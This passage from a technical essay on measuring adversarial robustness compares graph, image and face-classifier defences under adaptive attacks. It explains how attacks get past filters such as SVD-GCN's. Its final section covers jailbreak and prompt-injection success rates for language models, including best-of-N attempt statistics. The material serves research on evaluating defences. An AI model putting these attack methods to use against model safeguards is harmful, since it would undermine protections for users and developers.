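They recommend the same trick more generally, starting Meta-PGD from a graph altered by some other attack when it helps. The columns of the table are therefore not independent experiments. An attack that starts from another column's graph and improves on it will normally be at least as strong against its own target as the attack it started from. Some of the 15 wins for a model's "own" attack may therefore be partly due to work done on another model. This doesn't affect the upper bounds, but it weakens the table as evidence that attacks designed from scratch for one defence beat borrowed ones.

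### Attacks drawn from two or three models

An attacker with access to the graphs built for several models can use whichever does the most damage at each budget. The area under the curve is then at most the smallest area for any single attack, and it can be smaller if different attacks are strongest at different budgets. Mujkanovic and colleagues also tested such combinations and found that, for many defences, attacks transferred from some other model or group of models are strong.

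The table shows that, under poisoning, three attacks are nearly as effective as all eight. ProGNN's attack alone leaves an average area of 12.5 over all eight models. Adding SVD-GCN's attack lowers this to 11.0, almost entirely because SVD-GCN's own area drops sharply. Adding GNNGuard's attack lowers the average to 10.4, and using all eight attacks lowers it to 9.8.

Under evasion, the best single attack leaves an average of 31.3, and the best two leave 27.8. The best three, which are those for the GCN, GNNGuard and SVD-GCN, leave 25.0, while all eight leave 18.9.

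These averages include some models tested with their own attack. The five models outside the chosen three represent the case of a defence that is new to the attacker. Under poisoning, these five average 12.2 against the three borrowed attacks and 11.6 against their own. Under evasion, they average 32.4 and 22.6.

There is a plausible explanation for the contrast between poisoning and evasion, though the table can't prove it. In evasion, the attacker targets one fixed set of weights and can exploit its peculiarities. In poisoning, the model is retrained on the altered graph, so even an attack designed for that model has to work on newly trained weights. Changes that still work after retraining are perhaps more likely to harm a different model too.

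### How SVD-GCN fails

SVD-GCN has the lowest numbers in the table under its own attack, which hardly harms any other model. The difference comes from what SVD-GCN removes.

The inventors of SVD-GCN, Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, started from an observation about Nettack. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each with a weight called a singular value:

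A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The patterns are ordered from largest weight to smallest. In an adjacency matrix, the first few capture broad structure, such as large groups of papers that cite each other, and the many later ones add detail. Entezari and colleagues compared the weights before and after an attack by Nettack and found that it mainly changed the small ones. So they kept only the ten strongest patterns in both the adjacency matrix and the table of words, and trained a GCN on the result.

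They also gave a mathematical argument that the filter should remove Nettack's changes. Nettack's d + 2 changes to a target with d links all involve the target, so on their own they form a star. The largest singular value of a star with n links is √n, so for these changes it is √(d + 2), or about 2.2 for a paper with three links. The filter should discard the attack if this value is less than σ₁₀, the tenth-largest singular value of the graph. They estimated that at most about 0.2% of the papers in Cora-ML and Citeseer have too many links to meet this condition.

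Against Nettack, the defence was a clear success. The table shows the percentage of target papers classified correctly.

| | Citeseer | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, clean graph | 83 | 82 |
| GCN, Nettack | 2 | 1 |
| With the filter, clean graph | 80 | 76 |
| With the filter, Nettack | 64 | 59 |

Others have built on the same observation, for example in *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023).

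This argument is incomplete because the filter is applied to the graph and the attacker's changes together, so a change can become part of a strong pattern that is already there. Suppose a graph consists of one paper linked to nine others, and a few papers with no links. Its two largest singular values are both 3, and a filter that keeps two patterns reproduces it exactly. If an attacker links two of the isolated papers, this adds two new patterns of weight 1, which the filter removes completely. If the attacker instead links an isolated paper to the well-connected one, the star with nine links becomes a star with ten. The two largest singular values rise to √10, and there are still only two patterns. The new link therefore survives in full, even though by the argument above both links have a weight of 1 and neither should get through.

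Links to well-connected papers are therefore a way past the filter. To find the best ones, Mujkanovic and colleagues needed a gradient, and the gradient through the decomposition is very unstable. They replaced it with an approximation. If F is the filter, A the clean graph and D the attacker's changes, then

F(A + D) ≈ F(A) + D ∘ W

where ∘ multiplies the matrices entry by entry, and W gives each possible link a weight according to how well it fits the strongest patterns in A. A link that the filter would remove gets a low weight, so the search doesn't waste budget on it. This resembles BPDA for images. The same weights also repair Nettack, which otherwise keeps choosing links that the filter deletes.

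SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML was 24% when 2.5% of the links were changed before training. It fell to 9% when 5% were changed after training, which is worse than guessing at random among the seven topics.

SVD-GCN keeps an area of only 2 under its own attack, but the attacks built for the other models do much less damage. The most damaging of those seven leaves it 14 under poisoning, more than any other model keeps in its worst case. Under evasion it keeps at least 25, and only Soft-Median-GDC, with 29, does better in its worst case. Someone who tested SVD-GCN only on those seven sets of graphs could reasonably have concluded that it was among the best defences available.

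The filter also gives only partial protection against the other attacks. Under the GCN's evasion attack, for example, SVD-GCN has an area of 28 and the GCN has 21. The argument for the filter was about a handful of changes around one paper, whereas a global attack on 2% of Cora-ML's links makes about 160 changes across the graph.

SVD-GCN's attack leaves the other models with areas of 48 to 55. A likely reason is that the links that get past SVD-GCN's filter go to well-connected papers, and an ordinary GCN gives such links little weight. It divides the weight of each link by the square root of the product of the two papers' numbers of links, counting a paper's link to itself. If the target has three links, a false neighbour with two links has a weight of 1/√(4 · 3), or 0.29, while one with 20 links has a weight of only 1/√(4 · 21), or 0.11.

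### A disagreement about the threat model

Entezari and colleagues anticipated an attack on the strong patterns and tested one. They took Nettack's changes and replaced their largest singular values and vectors with those of the clean graph. On Cora-ML, this attack reduced the defended network's accuracy on the target papers from 59% under Nettack to 35%, and on Citeseer from 64% to 31%.

They decided that the attack wasn't a serious threat because it was noticeable. It altered how many links the best-connected papers had, and a statistical test could detect the change in the distribution of links. When they allowed only changes that left this distribution intact, the attack again affected mainly the weak patterns, and the filter worked. They concluded that their defence stops unnoticeable attacks.

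Mujkanovic and colleagues object that the altered matrix in this experiment isn't a graph, because it contains fractional links between papers across the network. Their own attack adds and removes whole links within a budget, and does far more damage.

But they place no limit on the attacker other than the budget. Their result shows that SVD-GCN isn't robust to small numbers of link changes, and researchers usually state robustness claims in those terms. It doesn't directly contradict the narrower claim about attacks that leave the distribution of links unchanged. A defender who monitors the best-connected papers might notice a sudden increase in new links to them. A real attacker might find those links hard to arrange, or very easy, since anyone can cite a famous paper.

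### What the strongest attacks look like

Mujkanovic and colleagues measured several properties of the strongest attacks. The table shows how many links the papers involved in the changes typically have, and what share of the changes delete a link rather than add one.

| Attack built for | Links per paper, global | Links per paper, local | Deletions, global | Deletions, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
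| GCN | 1.98 | 4.26 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| RGCN | 1.87 | 4.26 | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| ProGNN | 2.03 | 4.19 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| GRAND | 2.03 | 4.35 | 0.3% | 5.6% |
| GNNGuard | 3.18 | 5.56 | 1.2% | 13.9% |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 2.26 | 4.78 | 1.6% | 17.3% |
| SVD-GCN | 19.9 | 19.9 | 0.1% | 2.0% |

SVD-GCN stands out in the first two columns, as expected from how its filter works. The attacks on GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC stand out in the last two. Nearly all changes in the global attacks add links, but about one in six or seven changes in the local attacks on these two defences deletes a link.

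Deleting links is more useful to an attacker when the defence takes a median of the neighbours than when it takes an average. If a paper has three neighbours that all point to the right topic with a strength of 1, deleting one leaves both the average and the median at 1. Adding a false neighbour with a strength of −3 lowers the average to 0, so against an average the attacker should add links. The median stays at 1 however extreme the false neighbour is. To move it, the attacker has to change which side has the majority, and deleting a true neighbour helps as much as adding a false one. Deleting true neighbours is probably also relatively more useful against GNNGuard, because it filters out false neighbours that are too different from the target.

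Attackers tend to add links between papers with very different words, because those distort a GCN's sums the most. Jaccard-GCN deletes such links and GNNGuard gives them less weight, so an attack on either has to link similar papers. The two defences measure similarity differently, but an attack that gets past one has some success against the other. The poisoning attack built for GNNGuard does more damage to Jaccard-GCN than to any of the other six models it wasn't built for. Of the seven evasion attacks built for other models, the one for Jaccard-GCN does the most damage to GNNGuard.

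These differences led Mujkanovic and colleagues to doubt that any one way of altering a graph could defeat every defence. An attack on SVD-GCN has to use well-connected papers, which have little effect on a GCN, and an attack on Jaccard-GCN has to avoid the links between dissimilar papers that work best elsewhere.

In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) compared seven attacks and a range of defences in more than 453,000 experiments. On the Cora citation network, with one change allowed per target and the model already trained, the attacks made a GCN misclassify between 13% and 32% of the targets, compared with 6% to 8% for GNNGuard. GNNGuard's advantage is large, but most of these attacks were built on a fixed surrogate, whatever the defence. Ngo and colleagues cite the warning about non-adaptive evaluations but exclude attacks tailored to a defence's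 mechanism, arguing that attackers and defenders in practice don't know each other's methods.

They did run one of their attacks directly against the defended models, and it made only a marginal difference. This doesn't show that GNNGuard would survive a tailored attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that pointing a standard gradient attack at a defence can produce a weak attack, and that it often helps to switch off filters while computing the gradient, so that the search includes links the filter would block. GNNGuard's evasion area fell from 39 under the GCN's attack to 15 under their attack on GNNGuard itself.

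### The stored graphs as a unit test

Designing an adaptive attack takes time and skill, but anyone can reuse the damaging graphs it produces. Mujkanovic and colleagues published theirs as a unit test, a programming term for a quick check that any working program should pass. According to *GPromptShield* (2026), which uses the collection, it contains about 2,700 graphs, covering both citation networks, five splits, poisoning and evasion, and budgets from 0% to 15%.

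Suppose researchers claim that their new defence keeps 80% accuracy when an attacker changes 5% of the links. Anyone can test this on stored graphs within that budget without designing a new attack, and if accuracy falls to 73% on even one of them, the claim is false.

Passing is weak evidence that a defence is robust, as with any transferred attack, because the defence may have a weakness that none of the eight models in the collection had. Mujkanovic and colleagues give the example of SVD-GCN, which would partly pass if the collection lacked the graphs built to attack it.

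To estimate how much the test might miss, one can treat each of the eight models in turn as the new defence and leave its own attack out of the transfer table. Under poisoning, the best remaining attack comes within 5 points of the model's own attack for every model except SVD-GCN, where it falls 12 points short. Under evasion, the shortfall is 5 points for the GCN, 6 for RGCN and ProGNN, 10 to 13 for GRAND, Soft-Median-GDC and Jaccard-GCN, 21 for GNNGuard and 23 for SVD-GCN. Choosing the best attack separately at each budget would narrow these gaps somewhat.

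The test would therefore also rank the models incorrectly. Under evasion, GNNGuard's area is 36 when its own attack is left out, the second-highest of the eight models, but falls to 15, the second-lowest, when that attack is included.

Another weakness of a fixed public collection is that researchers could tune a defence, even unintentionally, until it does well on the stored graphs. Many graph defences, including SVD-GCN and Jaccard-GCN, were designed in a similar way. Researchers looked at the links added by a single attack, usually Nettack, found a property that set those links apart, and built a filter for it. A filter that also distrusted new links to well-connected papers, for instance, might cope with the graphs built for SVD-GCN and still fail against an attacker who knew about the filter.

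The collection also covers only changes to links, because only one of the seven defences' papers also considered changes to the words. Still, the test takes little compute, and it is harder than the single transferred attack that most defences had been tested against before. *Resilient Graph Neural Networks* (2023) was among the first papers to report results on it.

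## Whether a higher curve shows a more robust defence

Suppose defence A has a higher measured robustness curve than defence B. To conclude that A is more robust, one has to assume that:

- both defences face the same threat model, with the same attacker goals, access and budgets
- the summary suits the purpose, because curves can cross and different areas can then favour different defences
- the slack is equal, so the attacks came equally close to the worst case on both defences
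- both defences are equally well tuned
- the difference is too large to be due to chance.

A reader can usually check whether two curves use the same threat model and are summarised in the same way. GNNGuard's area under the curve against its own attack is 15 for evasion and 10 for poisoning, so comparing one defence's evasion result with another's poisoning result would be a mistake.

Tuning all the models equally takes more work. Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned nearly all their models, including the undefended GCN, but they used a single random split of the data and couldn't try every setting. It is therefore unclear whether all the models ended up equally close to their best performance.

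Chance matters most when defences have similar accuracy. In Scionis and colleagues' test of 1,000 images, two of the best CIFAR-10 defences kept 67.9% and 66.7% accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget, a difference of 12 images. If the two networks disagreed on 100 images and each was equally likely to be right on any of them, the difference would have a standard deviation of ten images, so 12 would be unremarkable. More test images would reduce this uncertainty but not slack, because an attack that misses a weakness on 1,000 images will probably miss it on 10,000.

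### When unequal slack reverses the order

Let M be a defence's measured robustness, T its true worst-case robustness and s the slack, so that M = T + s. The slack is never negative. For two defences,

M_A − M_B = (T_A − T_B) + (s_A − s_B)

The measured difference is the true difference plus the difference in slack. If A has the measured lead, B is in fact more robust exactly when

s_A − s_B > M_A − M_B

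Suppose A is measured at 50% and B at 45%. If these measurements are too high by 12 points for A and 10 for B, the true values are 38% and 35%, and the order is still right. If they are too high by 12 and 4 points, the true values are 38% and 41%, and the order is wrong. The same applies to areas under the curves and to the accuracy at each budget, so a curve that is higher everywhere can still belong to the less robust defence.

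Two defences are ranked in the right order if they have equal slack. The order is also right if slack inflates both defences' robustness by the same percentage, or if the leading defence has less slack than the other, in which case its true lead is larger than the measured one.

Of the two digit classifiers of Tjeng and colleagues, the larger led by 3.0 points under PGD. PGD overstated the larger network's robustness by about 1.4 points more than the smaller one's, which was too little to change the order. Among the CIFAR-10 networks with dummy classes, AutoAttack put standard adversarial training 8.4 points ahead of MART. The adapted attack showed that AutoAttack had overstated the leader's robustness by 18.7 points more than MART's, so the order reversed.

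Anything that hinders the search for adversarial examples, such as misleading gradients, raises measured robustness just as real robustness does. Someone who tests many defences and picks the one with the highest result is therefore partly selecting for measurements that overstate robustness.

### Three readings of a transfer table

A transfer table gives several upper bounds for each defence. Take three invented defences with these areas:

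| Defence tested | A's attack | B's attack | C's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Each column of the table compares all the defences under the same attack. From most to least robust, the order is B, C, A under A's attack; A, C, B under B's attack; and A, B, C under C's attack. Each defence comes last under its own attack, because an attack tends to have the least slack on its intended target.

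The real tables show the same pattern. In the global attacks of Mujkanovic and colleagues on Cora-ML, the model an attack was designed for comes last or ties for last in 13 of the 16 columns. Graph defences are usually tested with attacks designed for the GCN, and in that column all seven defences beat the GCN under both poisoning and evasion. But when each model is judged by the smallest area in its row, three of the seven do worse than the GCN under evasion and a fourth only equals it. A test that relies on attacks transferred from a GCN therefore favours almost any model that differs from a GCN.

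Another way to rank the defences is to read the diagonal, where each defence faces its own attack. In the invented table, this puts B first with an area of 0.30, then A with 0.20 and C with 0.10. This ranking is more trustworthy than one from any single column, but it is right only if the designers of the attacks did about equally well against each defence. It also leaves out any attack borrowed from another defence that works better than the defence's own.

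The envelope of each row avoids that last problem. If cⱼ(b) is the defence's accuracy under attack j at budget b, the envelope is e(b) = minⱼ cⱼ(b). Since e(b) ≤ cⱼ(b) at every budget,

∫e(b) db ≤ ∫cⱼ(b) db for every attack j

The envelope's area is therefore at most the smallest area in the row. In the invented table, each row's smallest area is on the diagonal, so the envelopes' areas are at most 0.20 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.10 for C.

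The area under the envelope of several attacks can be smaller than the area under any single attack's curve, and this can change the order of the defences. Let budgets run from 0 to 1. Suppose B's own attack leaves B with 60% accuracy up to a budget of 0.5 and 0% beyond it, while C's attack leaves B with 35% at every budget. The areas are 0.30 and 0.35, as in the table. The envelope takes the lower accuracy at each budget, so it is 35% up to 0.5 and 0% afterwards, with an area of 0.175. If A's own attack is the strongest on A at every budget, A stays at 0.20 and overtakes B. Readers can't tell this from the areas in the table, so researchers need to publish the curves too.

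If a new defence, D, scores 0.38, 0.36 and 0.37 under the three existing attacks, its smallest area is 0.36, compared with 0.30 for B, so D ranks first. But each of the other defences has been tested against an attack designed for it, and D hasn't. If we leave out every defence's own attack, the smallest areas are 0.45 for A, 0.36 for D and 0.35 for both B and C, so D ranks second. If someone then designs an attack that reduces D's area to 0.05, D ranks last.

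SVD-GCN would have had a similar history if nobody had attacked it directly. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that people who propose a defence bear the burden of proof and should make a reasonable effort to break it themselves.

### Slack in published comparisons

Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that their comparison of the defences with the GCN is a comparison of upper bounds on robustness. They think the GCN's bound is probably tighter, because several researchers had developed attacks specifically for the GCN. If so, any true advantage the defences have over the GCN is smaller than the measured one. That would strengthen the paper's main finding, that most of the defences hardly improve on the GCN, and weaken the remaining case for GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. However, the poisoning results give some reason to doubt that the GCN's bound is tighter, since three attacks built for other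 models damaged the GCN more than its own attack did.

Other papers use an adaptive attack against only one defence. *Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a detector that attacks every incoming image. An adversarial image usually lies just across a decision boundary, so a few attack steps are enough to change its label again. The detector flags images whose labels change too easily.

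They compared the new detector with four earlier ones, using attacks that were not designed to evade any detector. Each detector's score was the probability that it would rate an adversarial image as more suspicious than an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 images altered with Carlini and Wagner's attack, the best version of the new detector scored 0.999, and the two earlier detectors in that test scored 0.980 and 0.922.

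Zhao and colleagues then designed an adaptive attack on their own detector, which pushes images further past the boundary. Even at its strongest setting, only about 3% of the altered digits escaped detection, and none did when they added another detector for large changes. They didn't run this attack on the earlier detectors, because adaptive attacks are usually designed for one defence. That is a good reason not to reuse the attack, but the earlier detectors then needed their own adaptive attacks. The ranking of the detectors is therefore based entirely on non-adaptive attacks.

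The adaptive attack may also be weaker than it could have been. A more direct attack would try to raise the number of steps the detector needs. The paper dismissed this option partly because that number has no gradient, but attackers often get around this with a smooth approximation.

*GPromptShield* reports results under "adaptive attacks" that were not adapted to its own defence. The defence freezes the weights of a pretrained graph network and adapts the network to a new task by adding learned numbers to the descriptions of the papers in the graph. The paper describes adaptive attackers as knowing every detail of the defence, but it tests with stored graphs from the unit test, which Mujkanovic and colleagues had built to attack SVD-GCN, GRAND, GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN.

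In one group of tests, with five labelled examples per topic, the better version of the new defence kept 63% to 66% accuracy on all eight sets of graphs. No existing method with the same pretrained network exceeded 51%. Like D in the invented table, none of these methods faced an attack designed for it. The choice of graphs also made the test easier than it could have been. On Cora-ML, the poisoning attacks for SVD-GCN, GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN do less damage to other models, on average, than any of the other five. The attack for ProGNN does the most damage, but the paper doesn't use it.

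### A ranking that changed when the attacks did

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) measured how much privacy leakage the standard attack had missed. In these attacks, the attacker uses a face classifier to reconstruct recognisable faces of people in its training data. A separate classifier judges whether each reconstruction shows the right person, and the measured leakage is the share it recognises. A weak attack therefore makes a model look more private than it is, just as it can make a defence look more robust than it is.

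Most studies use one standard attack with fixed settings. Smith and colleagues kept that attack's image generator but tried two other loss functions, each with a learning rate ten times higher, and chose the most successful version for each model. The table gives the percentage leakage for eight defences and an undefended model on two face datasets.

| Defence | FaceScrub, standard attack | FaceScrub, strongest attack | CelebA, standard attack | CelebA, strongest attack |
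|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL-DMI | 15.1 | 45.9 | 28.1 | 51.3 |
| RoLSS-SSF | 34.3 | 49.2 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| MID | 39.1 | 59.0 | 47.4 | 78.1 |
| RoLSS | 47.4 | 63.1 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| NegLS | 10.5 | 69.2 | 34.0 | 35.9 |
| MIDRE | 45.6 | 70.4 | 16.7 | 25.8 |
| Trap-MID | 40.1 | 87.3 | 9.2 | 30.2 |
| BiDO | 75.4 | 87.6 | 36.2 | 52.1 |
| None | 82.3 | 96.9 | 45.9 | 69.5 |

Under the standard attack on FaceScrub, NegLS looked the most private of the eight defences, 4.6 points ahead of TL-DMI. But that attack missed 58.7 points of leakage for NegLS and 30.8 for TL-DMI, a difference of 27.9 points that far exceeds the lead. NegLS fell to fifth place once the missed leakage was counted. NegLS suppresses the gradients that the standard attack follows. One of the new losses borrows an idea from how NegLS trains its models.

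On CelebA, the ranking of the same two defences reversed in the opposite direction. TL-DMI had looked better under the standard attack, but that attack fell 23.2 points short against TL-DMI and only 1.9 points short against NegLS. So slack can depend on the data as well as the defence, and an estimate from one dataset may not hold for another.

The two defences with the lowest reported leakage on FaceScrub also had the largest proportional increases, 6.6-fold for NegLS and 3.0-fold for TL-DMI. One would expect this if picking the defences with the best results partly means picking those whose leakage was most underestimated.

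Earlier work on three defences found that models which resist adversarial examples better tend to leak more, and it treated newer defences such as NegLS as exceptions. Smith and colleagues fitted this relationship to the original three defences and an undefended model, then used it to predict the leakage of other models. The root-mean-square error was 28.1 percentage points with the standard attack and 20.5 with the strongest one, so some of the apparent exceptions were due to slack in the standard attack.

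The error fell to 15.6 points when they also replaced the classifier that judges the reconstructions with an adversarially trained one. Changing the judge can reverse the order of two models even when the attack stays the same. The usual judge recognised 82.3% of the faces reconstructed from an undefended model and 43.0% of those from a strongly adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained judge recognised 46.3% and 90.1% of the same images, respectively. Smith and colleagues don't treat either judge as correct, so the order of these two models remains open.

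### The Attack Optimality Index

Evaluators can estimate part of an attack's slack by comparing it with other attacks. The Attack Optimality Index is the score with which Cinà and colleagues grade attacks, and Scionis and colleagues also use it to grade sets of attacks. For a given model,

index = (U − area for the attack) / (U − area for the envelope)

U is the area that a useless attack would leave, and the envelope takes the best result of all attacks in a pool. Rearranging the formula gives

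area for the attack − area for the envelope = (1 − index) · (U − area for the envelope)

The left-hand side is the slack that the pool reveals.

The attack's slack also includes the gap between the envelope and the true area, which the index can't measure. Suppose U is 3.2 and all the attacks in the pool fail in much the same way, so the envelope's area is 3.0. An attack that leaves an area of 3.01 has an index of 95%. If the true area is 1.0, the attack's slack is 2.01, but the index reflects only 0.01 of it.

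Scionis and colleagues include only white-box gradient attacks in their pool, and they warn that it doesn't faithfully test defences that mask gradients or contain steps without gradients. On k-winners-take-all, for instance, the attacks in such a pool might give similar robustness estimates that are all tens of points too high.

For defences with usable gradients, the index helps to choose attacks. Scionis and colleagues measured effort in queries, where one query is a forward or backward pass through the model. Using 17 of their 30 defences, they built sets of attacks by repeatedly adding whichever ones raised the average index most per query. On the other 13, these sets had an average index of 98.9% under ℓ1 and 99.6% under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, with 12,000 queries per image. The averages for the two groups of defences always differed by less than 0.4 points. So the choice of attacks carried over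 to defences that weren't used to make it, although most defences in both groups relied on adversarial training.

### Whether the same attack is a fair test

Researchers sometimes defend a weak attack by saying that they used it on every model. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) saves computation by leaving out one of AutoAttack's four attacks, cutting the number of steps from 100 to 40, and testing only a quarter of the images. The paper acknowledges that this weaker attack misses some borderline images, but points out that the settings are the same for all models.

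Attacking two defences with the same settings can overestimate the robustness of one much more than the other. In tests by Huang and colleagues, stopping PGD after ten steps instead of 200 made one network look 52 points more robust, and another only two points.

AutoAttack is much stronger than ten steps of PGD, but its slack also varies. Under ℓ2, its index ranged from 93.7% to almost 100% on the 13 defences that Scionis and colleagues set aside. Some of this variation may come from joining ten measured points with straight lines, which overstates the area wherever the curve flattens.

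Results at a single budget avoid that problem, but the drop in accuracy still differs between networks. At the usual ℓ2 budget for ImageNet, the new attacks reduced one network's accuracy from 20.3% under AutoAttack to 15.5%, and another's from 27.5% to 25.6%. The order didn't change because the network that was already behind had the larger drop, which widened the gap from 7.2 to 10.1 points.

Differences of a few points matter little when the defences' accuracies are far apart, so a common attack as strong as AutoAttack will often rank adversarially trained networks correctly. It is much less reliable when the defences work in different ways, as when one of them uses dummy classes. A researcher who has to use a shortened attack can check it by running the full version on some of the images for every model. If the full version lowers accuracy by about the same amount for every model, the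 shortened attack compares them about as well as the full one would.

### Rejecting a defence early

Further attacks can lower a measured curve but never raise it, and Scionis and colleagues use this to save computation. Their set of attacks with 12,000 queries extends the one with 4,000. Suppose a team has tested an established defence A with 12,000 queries and wants to know whether a new defence B improves on it. They first test B with 4,000 queries. If its curve is already below A's, they can stop, having spent a third of the full cost, because

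B after 12,000 queries ≤ B after 4,000 queries < A after 12,000 queries

In the example, A is the CIFAR-10 defence with the highest index under ℓ∞, and B is the network trained against three distances. At the usual budget, A kept 66.7% accuracy after 12,000 queries, and B kept 36.0% after 4,000.

The rule correctly predicts what these attacks will find. It also favours B, which loses despite facing the weaker attack. But Scionis and colleagues conclude that B is less robust than A, and the rule doesn't establish this, because a stronger attack on A could still reverse the order. If A has an area of 0.50 and B has 0.40, and a new attack lowers A's to 0.30 while leaving B's unchanged, the team has rejected the better defence.

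In the CIFAR-10 example this is very unlikely. A new attack would have to lower A's accuracy by more than 30 points without lowering B's. AutoAttack also leaves A with 66.5% accuracy, and Yao and colleagues could hardly improve on that attack for similar networks. The risk would be serious if A were a defence like k-winners-take-all, which lost almost all its accuracy under a better attack. A team that has rejected B should therefore use any spare computation to attack A.

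### When a certificate settles the comparison

A proof for one defence can be combined with an attack on another. Let L_A be the accuracy that a certificate guarantees for A, and U_B the accuracy that B keeps under some attack. Then T_A ≥ L_A and T_B ≤ U_B, so

if L_A > U_B, then T_A > T_B

No future attack within the budget can change this order, because none can push A below L_A and a stronger attack on B would only widen the gap. The attack on B doesn't have to be adaptive, since any borrowed attack is enough if it pushes B below L_A.

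The certificate and the attack must use the same test inputs and the same threat model. For example, if the certificate for a graph defence assumes a single altered graph for all nodes, the attack on the other defence must also use one. A claim about whole curves requires A's certified curve to lie above B's attacked curve at every budget in the range. For a claim about areas, it is enough that the area under A's certified curve exceeds the area under B's attacked curve.

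How often this works depends on how tight the bounds are:

L_A − U_B = (T_A − T_B) − (T_A − L_A) − (U_B − T_B)

The certificate and the attack can settle the order only if the true lead is larger than the certificate's shortfall and the attack's slack combined. For the larger digit classifier of Tjeng and colleagues, the certificate guaranteed 58.0%, about 17.8 points below the true value, and PGD's slack on the smaller classifier was about 3.1 points. The total was about 20.9 points and the true lead only about 1.6, so it took exact verification to settle the order. With bounds like these, the method can separate a robust defence from a weak one but can't rank two good ones.

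A certificate can also be wrong if there is a mistake in the proof or the code. A valid adversarial example within the certified radius would contradict the guarantee, so certified defences are worth attacking too, even though every attack within that radius should fail. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes an audit in which the tester has full access to the model and may change or add training examples to bring out its weakest behaviour.

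### Attackers who don't know the defence

This analysis concerns the worst case, but real attackers seldom have full knowledge of a system. A defence's accuracy under one particular attack measures how well it holds up against people who use that attack, and slack is irrelevant. For that purpose, a single column of a transfer table is the right thing to read.

However, the answer holds only for that attack. In the invented table of A, B and C, defence A comes first under two of the attacks and last under the third. If attackers are equally likely to use any of the three, A is the best choice because its row has the highest average, 0.38 compared with 0.35 for B and 0.28 for C. If attackers know which of the three does the most damage to each defence, the smallest area in each row matters, and B is better. Attackers may also move from the first group to the second, because a defence that many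 people use is worth studying.

Tests that give the attacker full knowledge are useful even when real attackers know less. An ideal attacker can't do more damage by knowing less, so a model's true worst-case accuracy is a lower bound on its accuracy against any attacker with the same budget. Mujkanovic and colleagues add that a model which withstands strong white-box attacks is less likely to have weaknesses that a real attacker could find.

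But the defence with the higher worst-case accuracy may not be better against weaker attackers. One defence might keep 20% accuracy in the worst case and 90% against attackers who don't know about it, while another keeps 30% and 60%. Anyone who claims a defence is better in practice should therefore state which attackers they mean and test it with attacks those people could build. For attackers who know only the type of defence, that would mean attacks transferred from a substitute.

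## Comparing defences of language models

Attacks on images and graphs have a perturbation budget, but researchers haven't agreed on an equivalent for text. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, while a complete rewording may leave it unchanged, so the number of altered words is a poor measure of an attack's size. Researchers therefore usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, for which the attacker got what they wanted.

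Most of these tests use either jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model do something its developer has ruled out. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads while working for the user, such as an email or a web page.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that jailbreak success rates usually count a harmful request as one success if any of the attacker's attempts works. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public prompt-injection competition in which the rate is instead the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. By that measure, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time, but participants succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%.

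### Attempts in place of a budget

When the rate counts goals, researchers can plot it against the number of attempts, much as they plot image results against attack effort. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p at 1%, this comes to about 60% after 90 attempts, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate.

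The ranking of two defences can reverse as the attacker makes more attempts. Suppose defence A fails with a probability of 2% per attempt on every request, while defence B fails with a probability of 50% per attempt on 10% of requests and never fails on the rest. The table shows the percentage of requests on which the attacker succeeds at least once.

| Attempts per request | 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
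| Defence A | 2.0 | 9.6 | 18.3 | 86.7 |
| Defence B | 5.0 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Defence A looks better in a test with one attempt, but defence B is far better against an attacker who can try a hundred times. The attack success rate after one attempt depends only on the average chance of success, while the rate after several attempts also depends on how that chance varies between requests.

In practice, the chance that an attempt succeeds varies a lot between cases. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers in one benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent and each had the same 4.7% chance in every case, attackers would succeed 38% of the time with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred.

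Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, observed a swap between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The one that did worse on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. They model the chances of success across requests with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. After a large number of attempts N, the share of requests that the attacker still hasn't broken is then roughly

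(Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)) · N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function. Ten times as many attempts multiply the unbroken share by 10^(−α), and α is small when many requests have chances close to zero. Using 100 attempts per request, this model predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 points. Putting each request's observed frequency of success into the simpler formula gave an average error of 12.0 points. The simpler method treats any request that survived 100 attempts as unbreakable, so it underestimates the risk.

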